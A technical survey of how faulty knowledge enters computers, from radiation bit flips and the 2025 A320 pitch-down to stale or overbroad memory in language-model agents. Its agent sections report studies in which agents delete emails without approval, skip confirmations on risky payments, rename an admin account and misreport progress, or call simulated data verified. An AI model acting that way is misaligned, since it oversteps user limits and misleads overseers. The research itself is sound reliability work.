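According to NASA's 2007 review, the agency lost the Mars Global Surveyor orbiter after an update from the ground went to the wrong memory address and overwrote settings for the solar panels and the antenna. The error did no visible harm for five months. Then the orbiter turned one of its batteries towards the Sun, the battery overheated, and both batteries ran down. Because the antenna was pointing the wrong way, the orbiter could not report its condition to the controllers.

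### Parity and error-correcting codes

The simplest protection is a parity bit, an extra bit that makes the number of 1s even. The byte 10110010 has four 1s, so its parity bit is 0. If one bit flips, the number of 1s becomes odd, so the hardware can detect the error but can't tell which bit to repair. If two bits flip, the number stays even and the error goes undetected.

An error-correcting code (ECC) uses several parity bits, each covering a different group of positions. In the Hamming code for four data bits, the parity bits are at positions 1, 2 and 4 of a seven-bit word. Every position number is either 1, 2, 4 or a sum of two or more of them, and each parity bit covers the positions whose sum includes its own number. Position 6 is 4 + 2, so if that bit flips, checks 4 and 2 fail while check 1 passes. The numbers of the failed checks add up to 6, so the hardware flips bit 6 back.

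ECC memory in servers typically adds eight check bits to every 64 data bits, enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can produce the same pattern of failed checks as a single flip of a different bit. The hardware then wrongly flips that fourth bit and reports a successful repair.

Stronger codes need more check bits. The computer on Gaia, a European space telescope, has 32 check bits for every 64 data bits and can correct the failure of any two memory chips in a group (Hansen, Ecale and colleagues, *Correlation of Single-Board Computer Ground-Test Data and On-Orbit Upset Rates*).

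ECC memory protects data only while they are stored in it. Daniels points out that it does not help with upsets inside the processor, in registers (which hold the numbers for the current calculation) or caches (which hold copies of recently used data). Some processors protect their caches separately, but a number can still change as it passes through the arithmetic circuits.

### Checksums and multiple copies

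A checksum is a number calculated from a whole block of data. The computer stores it with the block, recalculates it later and compares the two. This works well for data that should never change during operation, such as a program or a network's weights, but software that checks the weights only when it loads them will miss a bit that flips afterwards. For data that change constantly, such as the rover's position, the software has to calculate a new checksum after every legitimate update. If a value is already corrupted when the software calculates the new checksum, it will pass every later check.

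Another method is to keep several copies of the data. The landing-gear software for the Airbus A380, which Daniels worked on, stored three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit flipped. If an upset changed one copy, the software could restore it from the others. Inverting one copy presumably also helped with faults that affect all three in the same way. For instance, if a power glitch set every bit to 0, three ordinary copies would still agree, but an inverted copy would no longer be the inverse of the others.

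None of these methods helps if the value was wrong before the computer protected it. If a defective core calculates the rover's position as 80 metres instead of 40, ECC memory will store 80 with valid check bits, and all three copies will be 80. The same happens when a program writes a waypoint over the battery charge, because the memory hardware treats it as a normal write.

To catch a wrong calculation, the system has to repeat it, preferably on different hardware. Gaia's computer has three processors that run the same calculation and vote on the result. Hansen and colleagues irradiated all three at once, and the test results matched their predictions from tests of single processors.

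### One flipped bit in a 32-bit number

The harm from a flipped bit depends heavily on its position. Computers often store numbers in 32-bit floating-point form, which has one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that form a whole number *E*, and 23 fraction bits that form a whole number *F*. For ordinary values, the number is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *F* / 2²³)

For 0.5, *E* is 126 and *F* is 0, which gives 2⁻¹ × 1. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping the first of these bits raises *E* by 128 to 254, and the number becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last fraction bit instead adds only 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, to 0.5.

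| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| First exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | About 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Last exponent bit | 1 |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | About 0.50000006 |

Of the 32 possible flips, 17 change the number by less than 1%. Many larger changes are also harmless, because the program overwrites the number before using it or makes the same decision with the wrong value. If the rover is choosing the nearer of two rocks, 10 and 50 metres away, a 20% error in one distance does not change its choice.

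A range check rejects any value outside set limits. If the limits are −1 and 1, it catches only one of the 32 possible single-bit flips of 0.5, the one that produces 1.7 × 10³⁸. The other 31 produce values inside the limits, including −0.5 and a number close to zero.

The rover's position of 40 metres is 1.25 × 2⁵ in this form. Suppose the software accepts any position from 0 to 100 metres. The 32 possible flips then divide as follows:

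- Six give impossible positions, such as −40, 160 or 10,240 metres, and the range check catches them.
- Seven give positions that pass the check but are wrong by between 2 and 40 metres: almost 0, 2.5, 32, 42, 44, 56 and 80.
- Nineteen move the position by a metre or less.

A bit flip that makes the value almost zero is probably the most misleading, because the planner will treat the rover as already back at base. This can happen to numbers of 2 or more, because their first exponent bit is a 1 and flipping it makes the number tiny instead of huge.

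A limit on how quickly a value can change would catch more of these flips. If the rover can't move more than 10 centimetres between updates, the software can reject all seven plausible wrong positions. It would still accept an error of 5 centimetres, which would rarely matter on open ground but could matter when the rover is placing an instrument on a rock.

### Fault injection in neural networks and driving software

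Researchers study these effects through fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt data and compare the results with those of a clean run. The floating-point format explains much of what they find in neural networks. Most weights are between −1 and 1, so their first exponent bit is 0, and flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. One such weight can outweigh everything else in its layer.

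In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong and colleagues flipped bits in image classifiers. Most of the networks had at least one weight in which a single flip cut accuracy by more than 90%. The researchers estimated that 40% to 50% of the weights in large networks had a bit that, if flipped, could reduce accuracy by more than 10%. If each of those weights has one such bit out of 32, only about 1.5% of random flips in the weights would do that much damage.

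Many weights can be corrupted with little effect, partly because common networks replace negative results with zero. A hugely negative weight therefore often just switches off one unit, while a hugely positive one passes an enormous number to the next layer. Developers can limit the damage by recording each layer's largest output during normal operation and capping later outputs at that value. Like any range check, the cap does not correct wrong values that fall within the normal range.

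Many language models store their weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has the same eight exponent bits as the 32-bit format but only seven fraction bits. The most dangerous bit is therefore one of every 16 stored bits instead of one of every 32. Eight-bit integers avoid the problem because no flip can move a value outside the format's small range.

In driving software, the timing of a fault matters as well as its size. *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), by Jha and colleagues, tested driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu. Several weeks of injecting random faults produced no dangerous situations, mostly because new sensor data soon replaced the corrupted values. The researchers then used a statistical model to predict which faults would be dangerous in which traffic scenes, and found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours. A wrong speed value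 that lasts a tenth of a second makes little difference on an empty road but can matter a lot when another car has just cut in.

Injecting faults at random can make developers overconfident, because even thousands of harmless faults may include very few that occurred when the car had little room to spare.

More recent experiments have focused on training large language models. Training divides the work among thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), which repeatedly combine their results. If 1,000 GPUs average their values for one weight update and one contributes 1.7 × 10³⁸, the average will be about 1.7 × 10³⁵, and every copy of the model will receive it. An error of 0.25 on one GPU would move the average by only 0.00025. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), which studies permanent GPU faults, notes that a fault in a single node can disturb the whole run.

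*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults during pretraining and compared their effects across bit positions, computing functions and stages of execution. It found that faults that begin in one place can seriously corrupt training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared healthy machines with defective ones that a cloud provider had taken out of service. Most errors in individual calculations were small, but the models could still end up with different weights from those trained on healthy machines, and the training error sometimes jumped suddenly.

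Flipping one random bit may also be a poor imitation of a defective chip, which can corrupt many values at once or make the same mistake every time. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that earlier work often relied on hypothetical corruption patterns. To get realistic ones, it simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU, using three million hours of simulator time.

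A hardware fault during training can also leave slightly wrong weights in the finished model. The developers then copy those weights to every robot or agent that uses the model, and the copies pass checksum verification. Replacing a robot's processor or memory would not correct the weights.

### How common silent corruption is

Large data centres provide the best figures because they have enough machines for rare faults to show up regularly. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) collects several. A six-month study at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published in 2007, found that 128 megabytes of the about 97 petabytes written on 3,000 machines were permanently corrupted, or about one byte in a billion. All 500 errors occurred on only 100 of the machines.

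At Meta, silent corruption affected about one machine in 1,000. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, a 2023 study by Alibaba's engineers, reports about 3.6 faulty processors per 10,000 among more than a million. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since a machine can contain more than one processor and the companies may have tested them differently. Both are too high for a manufacturer with thousands of vehicles to ignore. At Meta's rate, a fleet of 4,000 cars with one such computer each would have about four faulty computers.

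Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 GPUs. *LLM-PRISM* reports that the company attributed six of them (1.4%) to silent corruption, an average of one every nine days. Google estimated that such corruption occurred every week or two while it was training its Gemini models.

Meta's six events average one per GPU about every 400 years. At that rate, a fleet of 4,000 cars, each running one such GPU continuously, would have one about every five weeks. This is only a rough guide, because chips in cars have different designs and workloads, and a few defective GPUs may have caused most of the events. The true rate could also be higher, since Meta could count only the corruption that someone eventually noticed.

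### The A320 pitch-down of 30 October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air with the autopilot on, when its nose suddenly dropped. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to preliminary findings reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that collects the NTSB's public records. The crew diverted to Tampa, Florida. According to an early account relayed in the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, the aircraft lost 14,500 feet in five minutes, but this probably describes the later descent towards Tampa.

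The A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll, and three other flight control computers. According to a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to the other. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that JetBlue identified ELAC 2 as the cause from flight recorder data and replaced it. The NTSB had the ELACs examined at the French factory of their manufacturer, Thales.

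On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to replace version L104 of the ELAC software with the earlier L103+. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made this compulsory the same day. Airlines had to make the change before an affected aircraft's next flight, although they could first fly it without passengers to a place where the work could be done. The change was urgent because, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the fault could in the worst case move the elevators so far that the aircraft exceeded its structural limits.

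For most aircraft, the change meant loading the older software. The FAA estimated that the work would take three hours and cost $255 in labour per aircraft, and that about 550 US-registered aircraft might need it. Worldwide, about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the change.

The NTSB published its preliminary report on 29 January 2026. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have published a final report or determined a probable cause. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July, replaced the emergency directive. It still bans L104 but allows approved later versions as well as L103+. It still calls the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

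### What Airbus found

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis of the event had revealed that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". It told airlines more specifically that one type of ELAC, the ELAC B, was vulnerable when it ran L104 and was exposed to solar flares.

SIDC reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a single-event upset. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on whether Airbus thought of every other cause. Direct evidence may be impossible to get, because an upset leaves no physical damage and the next write to that memory location erases the wrong value. Investigators can only infer the corruption unless the computer recorded it when it happened, as the A380 landing-gear software did.

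The official documents do not name radiation as the cause. The NTSB's account refers to a concern about the ELAC's software design, and the directives refer to a malfunction of the ELAC.

### Solar radiation or cosmic rays

Several radiation specialists doubted that the Sun was responsible. In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer called the reference to "intense" solar radiation "somewhat puzzling", because the aircraft would have experienced only normal radiation for its altitude that day. SIDC found no solar particle storm in progress and considered a cosmic ray the most plausible trigger. Matthew Owens, a space physicist at the University of Reading, told *Astronomy* that cosmic rays arrive constantly and can occasionally cause the same problems.

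The evidence against a solar storm on 30 October is strong, since instruments around the world detect storms of that kind. But it doesn't contradict Airbus's finding about the computer, because a flipped bit is the same whether a solar particle or a cosmic ray flipped it. Airbus stated that solar radiation *may* corrupt the data, which would be true even if a cosmic ray had corrupted it on this flight.

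The source of the particle affects the estimated risk. If ordinary background radiation was enough to trigger the fault, it could have happened on any flight with L104. Airlines could have reduced the danger by watching space-weather forecasts only if the fault required a solar storm. The affected aircraft were still using L104 during the much stronger radiation of 11 November, yet the July 2026 directive cites only the October event. This is only weak evidence that storms add little danger, because the strongest radiation was brief and an upset has to hit a particular bit at a bad moment.

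The ATSB concluded that it had too little evidence to decide whether radiation had flipped a bit in a data unit on Qantas flight 72. *Astronomy* reports that this may have happened, while SIDC reports that investigators considered it extremely unlikely.

### Speculation about the software

Owens found it hard to see how a software update could affect the way radiation particles interact with a chip, and presumed that the older software makes the resulting glitch less serious. Software can do this, for example, by keeping three copies of a value or limiting how far one command can move the elevators.

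Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that the other computer channels did not cross-check and that lacked enough software protection, such as triple copies of critical data. This is consistent with the return to L103+, but so are other explanations, such as a change in how the two ELACs hand over control. According to a message in the mailing-list discussion, Thales told Reuters that the function in question depended on software Thales was not responsible for.

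Daniels is also surprised that the upset came so soon after the software's release, and infers that upsets are fairly common but that most aircraft systems cope with them. The radiation figures support the inference that upsets are fairly common. If Airbus is right about the cause, the particle caused the run-time fault, but the missing protection in L104 was a design-time fault that lay dormant until a particular bit flipped.

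## Outdated and false records in language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can act on false information even when its storage returns exactly what it wrote. The information may have been wrong when the agent stored it, or the world may have changed since.

### Where an agent keeps its state

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes an agent as a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The model retains nothing between calls, so the program must send all relevant information each time. This text, called the context, includes the user's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. Its maximum length is called the context window. To keep information for longer, the agent can write notes to files or store records in long-term memory, a database it searches during later tasks.

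Context, notes and long-term memory together hold the agent's operational state. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a stored record five parts: a key, a value, a time, a scope and a source. For example, a coding agent's memory might contain the key "main branch protected" with the value "no", recorded in March for the billing project, with the lead developer as the source. A note that reads only "the main branch is not protected" leaves out the time, scope and source, which a reader needs to judge whether the note still applies.

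### Facts that have changed

An agent might store "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". When a user asks for Sagan's current team, the agent searches for stored text similar to the question, and both sentences match about equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on 468 real facts that had changed at least once. A standard similarity search put an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time.

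However, the old version usually stayed in the context, where the language model could still use it. Murshed compared two memory systems that returned the same top result for every question and differed only in the other results. Without dates in the context, the accuracy of the final answers differed by 29.5 percentage points with one language model and 65.6 with another.

Dates can also mislead models. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested four small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts that combined current information with an outdated note. In one prompt, the calendar placed a meeting in Room B and the note placed it in Room A. The smallest model followed plain outdated notes in 19% of cases, and the others almost never did. The researchers then made the notes more convincing, for instance by dating them later than the current information. At the most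 convincing level, the largest model followed the note every time, and the smallest did so 63% of the time. The larger models could read the dates correctly, which may be why a false date misled them more.

Some records become outdated even though no new statement contradicts them. For example, a note that the user cycles to work becomes doubtful once the user moves to another city. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that models struggle to recognise when one change should invalidate related memories. According to Hu and Ramachandran, the best model in that study scored 55.2%.

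### Conditions lost in a summary

When the context window is nearly full, most agents have a language model write a summary that replaces the earlier context, a process called compaction. OpenAI's Codex CLI instructs the model to include progress, decisions, constraints, user preferences and next steps; *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints the instruction. Anything the summary omits no longer reaches the model unless the agent can find it elsewhere.

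In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, with the condition "don't act until I tell you to". Before its context was compacted into a summary, the agent deleted no emails without approval in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the condition. Across a wider set of tests, summaries and other ways of shortening the context preserved only 17% of such conditions on average.

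Coding agents lose some kinds of information more readily than others when their context is compacted into a summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the context. In real users' sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

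If the summary omits a prohibition, the agent may proceed as if it had permission. A planner that makes the closed-world assumption similarly treats missing facts as false.

### Misread results

An agent can also record something that never happened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for Alex to reply.

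Two of the results the agent received contained evidence of the mistake. But its context also contained its own false statement that it had asked Alex, so it waited, which was reasonable given that statement but could never finish the task.

### Notes applied too widely

A record can be true in the situation where the agent learned it but wrong in others. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent recorded this in a note. The researchers then gave the note to the same model in simulated situations with much more at stake, such as a large payment to an unverified account.

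Without memory, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With the notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of attempts, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%. The notes contributed to this, since 93% of those rated were broader than the user's instruction. According to one, the user did not want to confirm actions and the agent should "just proceed".

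Liang and colleagues distinguish between writing a note that is too broad and applying a record beyond its stated scope. To separate these errors, they replaced the note with the full transcript of the original conversation, which kept the original scope. The two models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of attempts, so better notes would have prevented only some of the harm.

Repeated rewriting can also make a record too broad. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a stored lesson from simulated science experiments that recommended a lighter, fire or oven for tasks that change a substance's state, even though some of those tasks require freezing.

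### StateWise and the protected branch

Peng and colleagues built StateWise, a program that looks for false records behind an agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. In their main example, a branch (a version of a project's code) is protected, meaning that developers may change it only through an approved procedure. The agent's memory has an outdated record that the branch is unprotected, so the agent proposes a force push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server.

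StateWise first looks for the records that led to this proposal. It removes or changes one record, leaves the rest of the context alone, and has the agent plan again. If *P* is the planner, *T* the task, *S* the retrieved records and *a* the proposed action, a record *r* is decision-critical when

*P*(*T*, *S* with only *r* changed or removed) ≠ *a*

The record is decision-critical because changing it to "protected" makes the agent propose a pull request, in which other developers review the code changes before accepting them, instead of a force push. A record about the preferred code style is not decision-critical if the agent still proposes the force push after that record changes.

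A decision-critical record can still be true, so StateWise next checks the branch's current status without modifying anything. It asks the developer about facts that only they know, such as what they intend. It then corrects the record, has the agent plan again, and checks the new proposal against safety rules and permissions. In the example, the agent opens a pull request.

The definition can miss records that support each other. If the memory also contained a note that force pushes to this branch were fine, changing either record alone might leave the proposal the same, so neither would count as decision-critical. Language models can also respond differently to the same prompt, so researchers need to repeat the test to tell whether a changed action is due to the changed record or to chance.

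### The audit and the 150 test cases

Peng and colleagues looked for such failures in 100 sessions sampled from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' work with coding agents. They used a language model to search for cases in which an agent relied on an earlier fact despite contrary evidence, with a visible consequence such as a failed task or an unsafe change. The model found 60 candidates, and 40 remained after a check of the cited turns and their order.

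One session can contain several chains, so this does not mean that 40% of sessions contained such a failure. The chains also remain candidates, because no one can tell from a log what the agent would have done with a correct record.

The researchers tested that question directly on 150 coding tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner. The agent had to act in 125 of the tasks and stop safely in the other 25. The first two rows of the table differ in only one record.

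| State of the record | Correct and safe, all tasks | Correct and safe, tasks that required action | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted, then diagnosed and repaired | 93.3% | 92.8% | 0% |

One false record more than halved the agent's success. Removing the record prevented most of the unsafe actions but few of the other failures, because the agent often needed the information to do the task. Requiring a person's approval prevented every unsafe action, but only 36.0% of the outcomes were correct. Prompting the agent to inspect its workspace again raised the share of correct outcomes to only 42.0%, and the agent skipped the inspection in 45 of the 150 cases.

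A false record can also impair an agent's performance on later tasks. In 32 sequences of four tasks, agents with an uncorrected record correctly and safely completed 1.0% of the tasks after the first. With StateWise, they completed 92.7%, about the same as agents with correct memory from the start.

StateWise's 93.3% is higher than the agent's 80.7% with correct memory, so correcting the record can't explain the whole improvement. The extra checks, the answers from developers and the second attempt at planning probably helped too. Running StateWise on the cases with correct memory would measure how much they contribute.

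The benchmark is also easier than real work in several ways. Each main case contains one planted defect, whereas an old memory may contain several that interact. The developers who answer questions are simulated. The researchers also specified for StateWise which facts each action could depend on and how to check them, but a real project may have no reliable way to check some facts. StateWise did perform equally well (93.4%) on the 106 cases with features absent from its development set, such as new repositories. But by the rule of three, even 150 cases without an unsafe action are compatible with an unsafe-action rate of 2%.

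### Where errors enter long runs

StateWise's tests begin with a false record already in memory. Wang, Wen and colleagues instead looked for the origin of errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Claude, a language model, read each log in full and identified the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure.

In 71 of the 95 runs, the fault first corrupted what the researchers call task and knowledge state, such as a plan, a list of facts or a belief about the contents of a web page. This count does not by itself show that faulty knowledge is the main problem, because it covers what each fault corrupted, and the researchers classified separately how each fault arose.

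| Origin of the first fault | Runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 |
| Invented fact, result or check | 25 |
| Misread or dropped observation | 10 |
| Faulty coordination between agents | 8 |
| Faulty tool or interface | 7 |
| Defective task description | 4 |
| External system | 1 |

In 75 runs, the agent itself produced the error by making a wrong decision, inventing something or misreading an observation. In 74 runs, the agent then kept the false content and reused it. It therefore seems that an agent usually creates a false record through a bad inference, then reasons from that record in later steps. The first fault typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run, which left plenty of time for the agent to reuse the false record.

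In 68 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but an agent acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent, for example, noted that some distances to gyms were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents tried to recover, they often changed the next action but kept the false belief, and none of these attempts fully removed the error.

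The classification depends on Claude's judgment, and the researchers had no second set of human annotations to compare it with. The timing of the first fault was within one step of existing human labels in 52 of the 88 runs compared. Perfect agreement was unlikely because the human labels mark the mistake that decided the outcome, which may come later than the first fault. The sample also consists mostly of single questions, so records from earlier sessions had little chance to cause faults. A similar study of agents that work on one project for months might find many more outdated records.

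### Faults that developers report

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied faults in the software around the language model. They examined 385 faults from 40 open-source projects and sorted them into 34 types, grouped under four headings:

- System infrastructure and reliability: 155
- Agent reasoning and control: 86
- Context and memory: 67
- Tools and integration: 62

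These figures add up to 370, and the paper does not explain the difference. Only eight faults concerned storing and retrieving memory. In most of the other context and memory faults, the software parsed or validated data incorrectly. Difficulty managing an agent's state was the root cause of 51 faults, fewer than mismatched data formats (101) or changes in other software that the agent depended on (79).

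False records may be more common than the sample suggests, because the researchers drew it from problems that developers had reported and resolved in the projects' code. If an agent's memory of a user contains an outdated address, the code may be working as designed, and nobody has a bug to report. Some developers who reviewed the taxonomy suggested adding semantic failures, in which the software runs normally but the content is wrong.

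Code faults can still produce false records. The CAMEL project's software mishandled timestamps when it wrote to memory. Hu and Ramachandran's results suggest that such errors could be harmful, since a date one day too late made larger models much more likely to follow an outdated note.

### Faulty knowledge or faulty inference

None of these studies can establish what share of agent failures is due to faulty knowledge, because each selected its cases differently. Peng and colleagues chose tasks in which a record mattered, while old records had little opportunity to affect the 95 failed runs.

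*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. It examines 355 cases in which an agent failed a task with memory after solving it in all three attempts without memory. A language model judged the cause of each failure. In 70 cases, only about one in five, the agent followed a wrong record. In 41 it followed a valid record outside its scope, in 45 it misused a valid record, and in 28 it overlooked a better one. The judge found no link to memory in the other 171, which may largely reflect normal variation between runs.

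Experiments can separate the two influences by changing one and holding the other fixed. The agent in Peng and colleagues' tests still failed 29 of 150 tasks when its record was correct, so a false record does not explain those failures. In the email experiment, repeating the condition after compaction reduced the sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. In those 13 sessions, the agent deleted emails even though the condition was in its context.

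A correct record would have prevented the force push, but so would checking the branch's status before overwriting it. The failure is therefore fully attributable to each fault, the incorrect record and the missing check, and these comparisons do not divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%. The results also depend on the model, since an outdated note that misleads one model may have no effect on another.

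Knowledge and inference are less separate in a language-model agent than in a planner, whose engine never edits the domain model. A language model writes many of the records it later reads, so a mistaken inference can become faulty knowledge. Its weights also mix knowledge with inference, so knowledge faults can be tested cleanly only in the written records.

To repair a fault, it may be enough to know which change would help. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) accept that some of their categories of cause overlap and recommend using whichever best helps to identify a remedy. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026) use two stored rules that each lowered an agent's score to show why the choice matters.

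One rule allowed an agent to drop a ball only if the target location was "reachable and valid", which the agent could not observe. The agent kept picking up and dropping the same ball until the researchers' program deleted that condition. The other rule was to keep only a film's main director when several names appeared, and it made an agent reject the correct answer to a question about a composer. The program treated this failure as a problem of scope and left the rule unchanged, and the rule later helped with questions about directors.

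## Detecting and tolerating faulty knowledge during operation

Validation before deployment leaves some faults in a system's knowledge, and others enter while the system is running. StateWise dealt with one kind by checking the records that determined an agent's action just before the agent took it. Robots, vehicles and aircraft also need ways to detect when faulty knowledge has affected their decisions, preferably in time to respond.

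### Why two planners can't check each other

The oldest method is to have several programs do the same job and compare their results. Powell and colleagues describe a system at Rome's Termini station in which three computers control the signals and switches. Different teams wrote the computers' programs in different languages, and the computers vote on every decision. If one computer's result differs from the other two, a separate hardware device cuts the power to its transmitter. Each flight control computer in the Airbus A320 and A330 contains two separately written programs, and another computer takes over if their results differ.

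This comparison works because a signal should be either red or green, and two correct calculations of an elevator angle should almost match. It does not suit planners, because two correct planners could choose different orders for visiting five rocks, and the comparison would report an error. Powell and colleagues therefore looked for ways to test each plan on its own.

### What each check can detect

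They propose four detectors:

- A watchdog timer raises an alarm if the planner has not produced a plan within a set time.
- A plan analyser tests a finished plan against a list of constraints before the system carries it out.
- A plan failure detector notices when an action fails during execution.
- A goal checker verifies, as the plan proceeds, whether the system has really achieved its goals.

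These methods perform differently on the five defects in the small rover model. Suppose the analyser has its own correct list of when each action is allowed, and the orbiter acknowledges every photograph it receives.

| Defect | First detector to respond | When |
|---|---|---|
| No Recharge action | Watchdog, unless the planner itself reports that no plan exists | Before the rover moves |
| No rule about the transmission window | Plan analyser | Before the rover moves |
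| 10 units of charge required before any drive | None | Never |
| Photograph supposedly delivers the picture | Goal checker | Minute 25 |
| Gauge reads 12 units instead of 10 | Plan failure detector | Minute 60 |

No detector responds to the excessive charge requirement, because the rover's plan is valid, every action succeeds and the photograph arrives, although the rover gets home half an hour late. Most faulty heuristics and cost functions would also go undetected, because they typically produce plans that work but are worse than necessary.

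When the model wrongly marks a photograph as delivered, the outcome depends on how often the goal checker runs. If it runs after every action, it detects at minute 25 that the orbiter has sent no acknowledgement. The rover is still in sunlight beside the rock, so it can recharge, transmit at minute 60 and be home at minute 90, as in the correct plan. If the checker runs only at the end, it does not detect the problem until minute 45. By then the rover is in the shade with one unit of charge and can neither transmit nor drive back.

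The analyser doesn't detect the false gauge reading because it reads the charge from the same gauge. The first sign of trouble is that the transmission fails, and by then it is too late to recharge.

Watchdogs are simple and common. *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Crestani, Godary-Dejean and Lapierre, 2015) mentions their use on a museum guide robot and a football-playing robot. But a timeout does not show whether the model is faulty, the heuristic is poor or the problem is just hard. If the limit is too low, the system gives up on problems it could have solved.

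Robots also use reasonableness checks, such as testing whether a speed is within the manufacturer's limits. Crestani and colleagues complain that developers usually scatter these checks through the code, so nobody has an overall view of what they cover. Most researchers who study monitoring concentrate on sensors and motors, and give less attention to faults caused by adverse situations. Crestani and colleagues also recommend separating detection from diagnosis, because an alarm generally shows the consequence of a fault rather than its origin. A failed transmission could result from a missing rule, a false gauge reading or a broken antenna, and only a broken antenna would justify switching to a spare.

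### Safety bags

A safety bag is a component that intercepts commands and rejects those that break its safety rules. Lussier and colleagues describe a robot architecture with such a checker between the software that carries out plans and the modules that control the hardware. The checker compares each request with the robot's current state and with conditions the developers wrote in advance. The group used the architecture on several robots, including a museum guide called Rackham.

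On the rover, a safety bag could block any transmission outside the window. It examines only the command, not the model or heuristic that produced it, so it would also work with a neural network or a language model. This makes it attractive for decision components whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

A safety bag can still permit a series of commands that ends badly. A rule against driving with fewer than 4 units of charge would let the rover set off from the rock with 5 and arrive in the shade with 1. The developers could add a rule that the rover must always keep enough charge to get back to sunlight, but the safety bag would then need its own model to predict where commands lead.

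A safety bag also relies on the operational state. If the stored position is wrong, the safety bag may allow a drive towards a cliff or block one away from it. Blocking a command also leaves the task undone, and if the planner still has the same faulty model, it may request the same transmission again.

### FTplan

The LAAS group's answer to this last problem is FTplan, a program that coordinates two or more planners with different domain models or heuristics. It contains no planning knowledge itself and is meant to be simple enough for engineers to show, or at least reasonably assume, that it has no faults. In its sequential version, only one planner works at a time:

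1. FTplan chooses a planner, starts the watchdog and requests a plan. It avoids the planner whose plan has just failed in execution, unless that is the only one left.
2. If the time runs out or the analyser rejects the plan, FTplan marks that planner as failed and tries another.
3. If the plan passes, FTplan clears the list of failed planners and has the robot carry out the plan.
4. If an action fails or a goal remains open, FTplan updates the goals that are still attainable and returns to the first step.
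5. If every planner fails in a row from the same state, FTplan reports the failure to the operator so that the robot can go into a safe state.

FTplan may return to a planner that failed earlier. This is sensible because a correct plan can fail when the robot meets an unexpected obstacle, and a faulty model can still work well in situations that do not trigger its fault.

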